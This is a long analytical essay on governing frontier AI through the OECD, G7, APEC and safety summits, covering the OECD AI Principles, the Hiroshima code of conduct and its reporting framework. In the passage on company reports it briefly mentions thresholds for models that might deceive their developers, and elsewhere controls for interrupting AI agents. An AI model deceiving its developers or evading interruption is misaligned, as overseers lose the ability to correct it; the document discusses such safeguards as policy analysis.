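# Economic forums and security forums as places to govern frontier AI

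## The forums and how to compare them

Governments use the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the risks their capabilities bring. A single general-purpose model can write computer code, answer questions about biology and carry out a long task with little supervision. In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a definition at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, places the frontier at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the frontier moves each time a better model appears.

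The signatories, including the United States and China, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". A model trained in one country can reach users and criminals in any other, so a government cannot protect its citizens by regulating only its own companies. Companies that sell in many countries would also rather fill in one set of forms than thirty. And a government that slows its own developers has to worry that a rival's developers will overtake them.

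No single organisation governs frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, covers what specialists call a "regime complex", a patchwork of forums in which different states take part. It includes the G7, the Council of Europe, technical standards bodies, government testing institutes and international summits. In July 2026 the United Nations added a dialogue on AI governance for all 193 of its members. Despite the number of forums, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant ones.

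### The economic forums

An economic forum is a body that works mainly on growth, trade or finance. Three of them have taken up frontier AI, and they differ a good deal in membership and in how they operate.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), founded in 1961 and based in Paris, has about forty member countries, most of them rich market democracies. The United States is a member, but China is not. Members normally decide by consensus, and a large permanent staff prepares their work. An OECD Decision binds every member that did not abstain when the governing Council adopted it. A Recommendation has no legal force, though members expect one another to act on it. The OECD AI Principles of 2019 are a Recommendation and therefore soft law, meaning an agreed international text that is not legally binding.

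Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 members around the Pacific, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. It calls them "economies", which allows Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) to take part alongside China. APEC's *How we work* describes decisions by consensus, equal weight for every member's view, and no binding obligations. A secretariat in Singapore manages its programmes, while the host, which changes each year, strongly influences the agenda. The leaders meet annually and issue a declaration. A leaflet from APEC (2019) includes the slogan "Economics, not politics" and claims that the lack of legal commitments makes it easier for members to raise topics that would be hard to tackle in a more formal setting.

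The G7 brings together the United States, Japan, Canada and four European countries (Britain, France, Germany and Italy), and the EU also attends. Its seven countries produced about 45 percent of the world's output in 2025, according to *What Does the G7 Do?* by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The G7 has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Its members act by consensus, and the presidency, which rotates yearly, chooses the priorities, according to Global Affairs Canada. Envoys called sherpas negotiate the texts before the leaders arrive.

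Most of the G7's work happens in separate tracks below the leaders. Finance ministers and central bank governors deal with banks, currencies and markets. Digital ministers deal with technical standards, data and the reporting that governments ask of AI companies. Foreign ministers and senior diplomats called political directors handle wars, sanctions and the spread of weapons. The finance and digital tracks are economic forums, while the foreign-policy track is closer to a security forum. Because the same leaders oversee all the tracks, an issue can move from one to another between summits.

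In *Organization without delegation*, Vabulas and Snidal (2013) ask why governments would choose a body with no treaty or staff, using the G-groups as their main example. They argue that states prefer informal bodies when they want to act quickly and flexibly, protect their sovereignty, or keep close control of information. The drawback is that these bodies have no staff to carry out what the leaders agreed after a summit ends.

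### Safety summits and security forums

The safety summits are a series of international AI meetings that began at Bletchley Park, and the name of the series has since changed with its hosts. The host government chooses the guests and sets the agenda, and the summit usually produces a declaration that governments can choose to sign. The series has no permanent staff.

A security forum is a setting that deals mainly with war, weapons or strategic risk. The term covers arms control talks, the summits on military AI, and meetings between leaders of rival powers. These differ widely in form. Arms control talks have sometimes produced binding treaties with inspectors, while a meeting of two presidents may produce nothing in writing.

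| Forum | Who takes part | Seats both the US and China? | What it issues | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | About forty countries, mostly rich democracies | No (US only) | Binding Decisions, non-binding Recommendations | Yes, in Paris |
| APEC | 21 Pacific economies | Yes | Non-binding declarations | Yes, in Singapore |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | No (US only) | Non-binding communiqués and declarations | None |
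| Safety summits | Whoever the host invites | Yes, at Bletchley in 2023 | Non-binding declarations | None |
| Security forums | Two rivals, or a wider group | Depends on the talks | Anything from treaties to spoken understandings | Only where a treaty sets it up |

### Coordination problems and restraint problems

Whether a forum without enforcement powers can settle an issue depends on what each side gains by breaking the agreement. The game theory tables below show this for two countries, A and B, that each have two options. The numbers show how well each country does, with A's result first and B's second.

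Suppose two countries want AI companies to report on their safety measures, and there are two possible report formats. Neither country minds which format they use, but companies and regulators can compare reports only if both countries use the same one.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both countries have settled on format 1, country A's result drops from 3 to 0 if it switches alone, even without any punishment from B. This is a coordination problem, in which each side wants to do what the other does, so an agreement holds without policing. The hard part is getting to the same format, and a meeting where everyone hears the same announcement may be enough for that.

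Now suppose the two countries are deciding whether to hold back from developing a dangerous capability or to race for it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a restraint problem, because each side gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Signing it therefore changes nothing by itself, and each side needs a way to check on the other.

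How much checking? If the countries face the same choice every year, the threat of future racing can keep them honest. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a game-theoretic study of labour markets and AI governance, gives a condition for this that is simple to work through with the numbers above. A country that cheats gains 1 in the year it cheats, since it gets 4 in place of 3. If the other side finds out and races from then on, the cheat gets 2 in place of 3 and so loses 1 in every later year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's result compared with this year's, so that all those later losses together come to δ/(1−δ). Let ψ be the chance that the other side detects the cheating. Then cheating does not pay as long as

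ψ × δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1.

If detection is certain, a government has to value next year at least half as much as this year to keep the bargain. If the chance of detection is one in ten, that weight, δ, has to be at least 10/11, or about 0.91, which is a lot of patience to expect from a government that may face an election. Better inspection lets less patient governments keep the bargain.

The political scientist Arthur Stein drew this distinction for international agreements in general in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). He wrote that coordination is self-enforcing and can rest on conventions, whereas collaboration, his term for the answer to problems like the racing one, is more formal and needs ways to watch for cheating and secure compliance. His examples of coordination included product standards and the rules for radio and air traffic. His examples of collaboration included the American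 and Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms and the International Coffee Agreement, in which countries shared out the market. Stein also doubted that repeated dealings alone would keep rivals honest. He argued that states can disappear and that the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation leads states to defect unless they have an agreement to rely on.

Later work applies this distinction to AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that places AI systems in game-theory scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and standard-setting as coordination. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates with a rival over autonomous strike drones, and the minister's best outcome is to speed up while the rival keeps to the limits. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants responded to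 their opponent's previous move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They were individuals playing a simplified game, so this is at most a hint about how governments behave.

Compliance is especially hard to check with AI because software is easy to copy and much of the work on it is invisible from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state determined to cheat might spend billions of dollars to evade inspection.

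*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be so dangerous that even the winner would do worse than under mutual restraint. In the table above, this lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to below 3, say 2. Each country then does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by racing if it expects the other to race. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, since mutual restraint holds once both sides believe in it. But they still need a reason to believe in it, and inspection is one of the few things that could provide one. Which dilemma applies depends on how leaders judge the danger, since a leader who thinks the risk is exaggerated would still put the lone racer's payoff at 4.

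### Which forum for which problem

Economic forums should therefore do better on coordination problems than on restraint problems. They bring together the officials who write standards and reporting rules, and they work by consensus and soft law, which are enough for a self-enforcing agreement. But they have no inspectors, and members can abandon a non-binding text without legal consequences. Restraint problems should go better in security forums, if they go well anywhere, because officials there are used to counting each other's weapons and bargaining with people they do not trust.

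Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to the whole scheme. He argues that sorting issues into two boxes misreads what leaders face, because almost every agreement involves both problems, one after the other. There are usually many ways to write a treaty and the parties rank them differently, so they first have to bargain over which version to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. For example, choosing a shared form for reporting AI accidents is a coordination problem, with some haggling if each side prefers the form its own companies already use. Getting companies to fill it in honestly is an enforcement problem with the same 4, 3, 2, 1 pattern as the racing table, because a company that admits a serious failure while its competitors keep quiet about theirs may lose customers to them.

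Fearon adds that the more the parties expect a deal to last, the easier it is to enforce, but the harder they will bargain over its terms, since they will have to live with them. This suggests a less flattering explanation for quick agreement in economic forums, that governments may sign readily because they do not expect the text to bind them for long. The objection seems right to me as a description of most AI issues, but the prediction is still useful when applied to parts of issues rather than whole ones. I would expect an economic forum to agree on the form and struggle over the honesty.

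Governments also may not take a problem to the forum that suits it. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) argue that states start with the forum that already handles such problems and use it if the result is good enough, rather than comparing every option. If it isn't, they select among other existing forums, then try changing the rules of one, and create a new one only as a last resort. A new virus goes to the World Health Organization more or less automatically, but AI had no such obvious forum, so governments had to look for one. China has proposed creating a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to set it up by the summer of 2026, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Otherwise, governments have mostly added AI to meetings they were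 going to hold anyway. A restraint problem can therefore go to trade ministers simply because they already had a meeting scheduled.

Membership also complicates the comparison. China does not belong to the OECD or the G7, so members of those forums may have agreed easily because they already thought alike, regardless of the kind of problem they were working on. APEC is the most useful test of the three economic forums because it includes both the United States and China.

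### Four tests of a durable commitment

A commitment that was easy to make may be just as easy to drop. A commitment counts as durable if it passes at least some of four tests.

One test is whether a forum's text reappears after a change of host or government. In May 2026, around a meeting of the G7's digital ministers, the group updated the reporting framework that grew out of its 2023 Hiroshima process on AI. Tanner and colleagues record that the leaders' texts the following month did not mention the process. Officials often copy paragraphs from last year's text, so an omission is usually more informative than a reappearance.

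Another test is whether a named body has both responsibility for the work and the money to do it. The G7 has no staff of its own, so it has to borrow staff from others, and a task without a budget tends to depend on the enthusiasm of whoever holds the presidency.

Reporting is more demanding for signatories when each company or government publishes what it has done under its own name. Outsiders can then compare signatories and catch false claims, which they cannot do if a report gives only totals for the whole group. Named reports can still be vague, though.

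The last test is whether anyone made a sacrifice because of the commitment, such as delaying a product, disclosing something embarrassing, spending money, or giving up an advantage. In the racing table, this means taking the 3 when the 4 was available. Such a sacrifice is the strongest evidence of the four and the hardest to find. A coordination agreement can succeed without it, since using the common format requires no sacrifice and wide use is already success. A restraint agreement that passes only the other three tests has produced documents but no demonstrated restraint.

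Even conduct that takes money or effort can be misleading evidence that a promise worked, because the signatory might have done the same without it. A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities can pledge to test them and comply perfectly without changing anything. A country without the chips to join a race can pledge not to race. Coordination agreements raise a different doubt. Everyone will use the common format once it exists, but they might have drifted to the same one without a summit, perhaps by copying the largest market.

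Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so evidence of its effect is always indirect. It helps to know what the signatories were doing before they signed, and whether similar companies or countries that stayed out behaved differently. The strongest evidence is a signatory keeping a promise after it became inconvenient, because a competitor pulled ahead or a new government had other priorities. Such cases are rare, and without one, even perfect compliance is weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

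## The OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles, formally the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, so they have the longest record to apply the four tests to. The OECD adopted them in May 2019 and revised them in 2023 and 2024.

### A year of drafting

The OECD held two conferences on AI before its digital policy committee decided, in May 2018, to set up an expert group. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft and approved it in mid-March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

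The group had more than fifty members, whose names the OECD published. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired it. Members came from the European Commission and 23 countries, including Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, none of which belongs to the OECD. No members came from China. IBM and Microsoft had seats through the OECD's business advisory body, and OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading AI developers, each had an invited expert. Trade unionists, privacy campaigners and academics from Harvard and MIT also took part. USCIB, an American business association, later wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the result.

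The unions had less success with their request to make simulation and validation obligatory when developers test AI. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) listed this among its priorities in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* around the time of the first meeting, but the adopted text does not require it.

### Values for AI actors, advice for governments

The first half of the Recommendation sets out five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that help build, deploy or run AI systems. AI should benefit people and the planet. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. They should disclose enough for people to know when they are dealing with an AI system and to challenge an output that harms them. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life. Finally, AI actors should be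 accountable, which includes keeping track of data and decisions so that someone can later work out why a system behaved as it did.

The second half is advice to governments. They should fund research, widen access to data and computing power, and let companies test new systems in controlled conditions. They should also help workers adapt to AI and cooperate on technical standards and on ways of measuring AI.

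Ministers updated both halves in May 2024, after chatbots had spread around the world. They added references to disinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability. Under the addition most relevant to frontier AI, people should be able to safely override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". But this applies only "as appropriate", and similar qualifiers appear throughout the text. The text doesn't name any capability that would be too dangerous to release or any test that developers must run.

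### The G20 version

The G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia as well as the G7 countries, took up the principles less than three weeks after the OECD adopted them. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019, under Japan's presidency. In G20 (2019), the ministers attached to their statement a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text, which repeats the five values nearly word for word, including democratic values.

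The ministers "supported" the values but only "took note" of the advice to governments, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a text without endorsing it. They also called the whole annex non-binding. China thus accepted a list of values for AI developers without adhering to the Recommendation, which the OECD expects adherents to do their best to implement.

In 2020, G20 digital ministers supported both halves of the text, each promising to advance them "in accordance with national priorities", according to Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. G20 leaders returned to the principles in Rome in 2021 and New Delhi in 2023. They reaffirmed the principles again in Johannesburg in November 2025, although the United States boycotted that summit, as Lokmat Times' *South Africa G20 Leaders' declaration takes forward priorities set by India* (2025)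 reported.

Such texts can require very little. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) graded members on a related promise to cooperate and hold further discussions on governing AI, and every member, including China, scored 100 percent. The actions that counted for Argentina included a seminar on web accessibility and AI.

### One definition in several laws

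The Recommendation also defines an "AI system", and this definition has had more effect on law than any other part. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. Chatbots fitted it badly, because the essay a chatbot writes is not obviously a prediction or a decision, and because a chatbot learns much of what it does from examples, without anyone spelling out the goal. The OECD's governing Council adopted new wording in November 2023.

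| Element | 2019 | Since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Defined by humans | "Explicit or implicit" |
| How the system works | Makes its outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content |
| What the outputs affect | Real or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments |
| Differences between systems | Levels of autonomy | Levels of autonomy and of adaptiveness after deployment |

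The definition's scope depends largely on the word "infers," which roughly separates a spam filter that has learned what junk mail looks like from a payroll program that applies tax rates someone typed in.

In a report to its ministers, the OECD (2024) recorded that two legal texts, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, had adopted its updated definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The OECD now also lists the United States and the United Nations as users of its definition and its account of an AI system's life cycle, though the list includes use in guidance as well as in legislation.

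This is a practical example of the coordination problem from the first section. A company that sells in several jurisdictions has to find out whether its product counts as AI in each one. If they all use the same definition, the answer should be the same everywhere, though the duties that follow can still differ.

Europe might not have adopted the same wording without the OECD. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act tied its definition of AI to a list of techniques, such as machine learning, and the final law dropped the list. This suggests that the OECD's wording displaced the Commission's own approach. But the EU takes part in the OECD's work, so European officials helped shape both texts and influence probably ran in both directions.

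### Who has joined, and the Toolkit

Forty-two countries initially adopted the principles, including all 36 OECD members at the time and six others, such as Argentina and Brazil, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The number had reached 46 by 2021 (OECD, 2022) and has grown slowly since. The OECD's overview page lists 47 adherents, but the current figure is probably 48, because the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* already gave 47 in 2024, counting the EU, and Saudi Arabia joined a year later, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025).

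The OECD has reached more countries through the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France founded in 2020 to run joint research and pilot projects. The two organisations merged their AI work in July 2024. The partnership then had 44 member countries, including India, Senegal and Serbia, and grew to 46 when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to the OECD. China is not a member. The partnership's OECD terms of reference rule out legally binding obligations for members.

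In June 2026 the OECD presented the AI Policy Toolkit, its latest attempt to put the principles into practice. An official chooses one of six areas, such as data governance or skills, and spends 15 to 30 minutes recording which policies the country has, plans or lacks. The tool then lists the gaps and searches a database of more than 2,000 policy initiatives for examples from other countries. According to the OECD article introducing the toolkit, "the hardest part is rarely agreeing on principles", and officials struggle more to find concrete examples that worked. None of the six areas covers testing frontier models.

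According to the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* page, the tool does not score or rank countries, and other governments cannot see a country's answers. Officials had consistently asked for guidance without enforcement in workshops and interviews, according to the design notes in the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. An official may well admit a gap more readily in private, but outsiders then cannot check whether the government closes it.

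### What the reviews measured

The OECD reviewed implementation of the principles in 2021, 2023 and 2024, mostly by counting policies. Twice a year it invites national contact points to report what their governments are doing, and by January 2024 they had entered 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Of the 46 countries that had adhered, 41 had a national AI strategy and three were writing one. In 2017, only a few countries in the world had a strategy. The 2024 report concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation.

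Adherents and the EU reported 850 of the initiatives, or about 18 each, while the 23 or so jurisdictions that had not adhered reported 170, or about 7 each. The gap is weak evidence of the principles' effect, because adherents are generally richer and have more staff to run programmes and fill in surveys. Many governments would also have written an AI strategy in those years without the principles. The cases where the OECD could identify direct use are better evidence. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles in their national strategies, and Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for their public sectors.

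A separate questionnaire asked adherents how useful they found the principles, and most were positive. The main complaint was that the values are too general to turn into practical measures, and several governments thought that regulation would also be necessary. One wanted more work on whether the principles can deal with the risks of frontier systems. According to the report, "most Adherents" see cyberattacks and disinformation as the main dangers of advanced AI, but the chart beside that finding draws on only seven responses.

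No review measured whether companies had changed their behaviour or whether any AI system had become safer. Reports to the Council are also infrequent, with the next due by 2029 and at least one required every ten years after that.

### How durable, and at what

The principles do very well on repetition. Their core has survived two revisions, and G20 meetings under five different presidencies have endorsed or reaffirmed it. In the United States, the first Trump administration backed the original version and the Biden administration backed the 2024 update.

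A working party of national officials has overseen the OECD's AI work, including the principles, since 2022, with advice from a network of more than 400 outside experts. Some of the funding is less secure because it comes from individual governments. Germany, for example, supports the programme on AI and work.

Named reporting is only half there. Anyone can look up a country's policies in the public database, but governments write their own entries and the OECD does not vet them for effectiveness. (Companies publish reports under their own names in a different exercise, which grew out of the G7's code of conduct.)

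The Recommendation does not appear to have led any government to give up an advantage or any company to delay a model. This matters little for its definition of an AI system but a great deal for its principle that systems should be safe, because a developer may have to spend time and money to follow that principle.

The definition is arguably the most lasting thing any forum in this field has produced. Declarations need reaffirming every year, whereas courts and companies have to use a definition in a statute until a legislature changes it. The OECD's earlier privacy guidelines also underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to an OECD text in CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*.

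The OECD's definition of an AI system gives governments a shared vocabulary, but it covers spam filters and frontier models alike, so it cannot be used to identify the systems that governments worry about most. When EU lawmakers wanted extra duties for the most capable models, they had to write a separate category with its own threshold for computing power. The OECD definition does not specify where to draw that line, who should test the models, or what should happen when a model fails.

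For frontier AI, the reply is the stronger argument. The OECD definition has lasted because countries benefit from using the same one, whereas holding back a profitable or militarily useful model means giving up an advantage. Shared definitions could still help more with dangerous cases than they have so far. By 2024, an OECD expert group was working on a common definition of an "AI incident" and a format for reporting one, which would let regulators compare failures across countries if companies reported them honestly.

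The G20 annex also left out the definition. China has therefore endorsed the OECD's values, which are general enough for almost any government to accept, but not the definition that has been written into law.

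## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct, narrower than the OECD principles, for the organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. It then asked the OECD to collect reports from those organisations, and the OECD publishes them under the organisations' names. The OECD calls this reporting framework the only international one of its kind, so the reports are the best available evidence of how much a forum without inspectors can learn about frontier AI.

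### From Hiroshima to a questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. The work then went to the G7's digital track, where ministers adopted a package in December 2023 that the leaders endorsed (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). The package contained guiding principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for developers.

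The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk policies, and protect their models from theft. The remaining actions cover marking AI-generated content, safety research, using AI on problems such as climate change and health, technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and copyrighted work.

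At first nobody was responsible for checking whether developers followed the code. Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, made the code's use one of its priorities, and that March the digital ministers committed in Trento to monitoring it. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from a task force of 17 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The final version opened on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, with a first deadline in mid-April.

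Japan also wanted support for the process outside the G7. A Friends Group of governments that back its aims had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026. A Partners' Community of 27 international organisations and companies encourages developers to report. The Friends Group adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US advocacy group in the Partners' Community.

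### Thirty-nine questions

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the questionnaire, has seven parts. The OECD linked each part to particular actions in the code.

| Part | Questions | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks and tests for them |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it reduces risks and protects its models and data |
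| Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Who is responsible, and how it records and shares incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | How users can recognise AI and its output |
| Safety research | 4 | What research it pays for or takes part in |
| Human and global interests | 4 | What it does for education and social goals |

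Most of the questions take free-text answers of any length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how much information is already available. The OECD publishes the answers in full, but warns on its public table of reports that it does not review, screen or verify them.

The opening question asks how an organisation defines and classifies the risks of AI, including "unreasonable" risks, a term the form does not define. This is probably the most important question in the form for frontier AI, because a developer that has decided which risks are unreasonable has partly decided when it would hold a model back.

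OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company classifies risks. OpenAI scores its models on several dangerous capabilities. A model that scores "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. Separately, the company sorts risks by likelihood and impact into those it accepts, those it has to reduce and those it considers unacceptable. The report lists eight kinds of risk, including help with biological attacks, loss of privacy and unfair treatment of some groups of users.

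In Anthropic's report of the same title (2025), the answer is one sentence referring the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub, a part of its website. Anthropic answered most of the other questions in the same way. This saves a company from writing everything twice, and the linked pages may well contain more than OpenAI's answer does. But the pages can change after the report is filed, and the report does not preserve the earlier text. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page, which holds the risk section, now describes how the company complies with SB 53, a California law that did not exist when Anthropic filed its report in April 2025.

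A government official could not tell from these answers whether OpenAI or Anthropic would stop sooner if a model turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI's answer gives a rule but no model's score, and Anthropic's gives neither. Google's report (2025) describes thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels", one set for misuse and another for models that might deceive their developers. The answers don't show whether these levels are stricter than OpenAI's "High".

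### What researchers found in the first reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), written for the OECD, analyses 20 submissions from the first reporting cycle. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), by three academics in Japan, draws on interviews with staff at 11 of the first 19 participants. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The interviews took place in April and May 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke anonymously and for themselves. The researchers could not arrange interviews with the other eight participants, including Anthropic.

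Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two US non-profits, used a wider range of sources. They read 24 reports and collected 110 survey responses, including some from organisations that had not filed a report. They also interviewed designers of the framework, campaigners and company staff. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation, so the survey leans towards people who study AI policy.

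The OECD's own assessment is the most favourable. According to the summary in its *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms have more advanced evaluation methods. Tools for marking AI-generated content are still rare outside some large firms. These findings rely on the companies' own reports.

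Bogen and colleagues were less impressed by the contents. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Their appendix lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores that would let an outsider judge how well those tests worked.

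The form caused some of this vagueness. A question that begins "Does your organization" is easy to answer with a yes and a general paragraph, and many interviewees told Ema and colleagues that they could not work out what information some questions required or how much detail to give. But Bogen and colleagues found that companies under heavy public scrutiny, which have the staff to answer fully, sometimes gave less detail and relied on documents they had already published. Some interviewees in Japan had likewise answered mainly by rearranging public information. These companies' reports added little to what a determined reader could already find.

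Participants reported that filling in the form helped their organisations by making legal, technical and management teams talk to one another and by showing where nobody was clearly responsible. Several Japanese companies found this coordination difficult. These changes may be worthwhile, especially in a company new to AI governance, but a developer can make all of them without delaying a model.

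### The objection to scoring

One official purpose of the reporting framework is to make companies' measures comparable. But when Ema and colleagues presented criteria and a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. The researchers accepted much of the objection. In their slides for the OECD (Ema Lab, University of Tokyo, 2025), they warn auditors, rating agencies and journalists that the reports are not meant for rankings or scores that ignore differences between business models. They also cite Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working well once people aim for it.

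The participants' argument against a league table has some merit, though they had an obvious interest in avoiding one. If two developers have the same security weakness, and one admits it while the other claims its procedures are robust, a ranking based on the reports would put the honest company lower. Because nobody checks the answers, the other company is unlikely to be caught. The next year, both would claim their procedures are robust. This is the enforcement problem that Fearon expected to find behind agreements on a common format, and a published ranking would make it worse.

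Refusing to compare companies also has drawbacks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with better practices than its competitors gains little from filing if outsiders can't see the difference, while companies with gaps have reason to resist any change that would expose them. But a ranking without checks penalises companies for being candid.

Checking companies' answers would ease both difficulties, since companies could then be ranked lower for false answers instead of honest ones. Ema and colleagues thought that outside audits might fit better in a separate scheme. Bogen and colleagues proposed the more modest step of having each company report which parts of its answers an independent auditor had examined, who the auditor was, and what the audit found. Readers could then at least tell audited answers from unaudited ones. This would also cost companies money, and a voluntary scheme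 is likely to lose participants if taking part becomes more expensive.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, at an event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris, during France's presidency. According to OECD (2026), organisations from seven countries had tested the new version, which was meant to bring in more participants, particularly small and medium-sized firms. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft took part in the informal task force that developed it.

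Respondents now start by choosing a role. A model developer builds and trains models, an application developer makes products that use them, and a deployer puts those products into use. Each question lists the roles recommended to answer it, so a firm that only uses a chatbot need not explain where the training data came from. Many open questions have become tick boxes followed by a request for explanation. These changes address several complaints about the first version and should make at least the tick-box answers comparable.

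The change of audience is easy to see, but version 2.0 also has sharper questions about frontier AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes these:

- how the organisation sets the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, with a reference to the pledges on dangerous capabilities that developers made in Seoul in 2024
- whether any government AI safety or security institute takes part in its testing
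- who has the authority to approve the deployment of a model, and what evidence they need
- which controls it applies to AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence, such as limits on the tools they can use or a way to interrupt them.

The question about thresholds replaces the undefined "unreasonable risks" of 2025 with something a developer can answer precisely, although an organisation without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead. The question about government institutes takes a yes or no answer, which is easy to compare across companies. But it does not cover which models the institute tested, whether it tested them before release, or what it found, so a developer that gave an institute one old model for a week could truthfully answer yes.

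### Who came back

On 30 November 2026 the OECD's public table listed 60 reports, 25 from the first cycle and 35 from the second. The first-cycle reports appeared between February and December 2025. The OECD published 31 second-cycle reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November.

One American entry in each cycle has no company name, and both are almost certainly Google's. The first is dated 18 April 2025, the date of Google's report, and the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Google among the first 19 participants. The list of companies that pledged to use version 2.0 has a similar gap where Google would appear alphabetically.

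With Google included, 16 of the 25 organisations in the first cycle have reported again.

| | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Reported in both cycles (16) | Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, MGOIT, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS |
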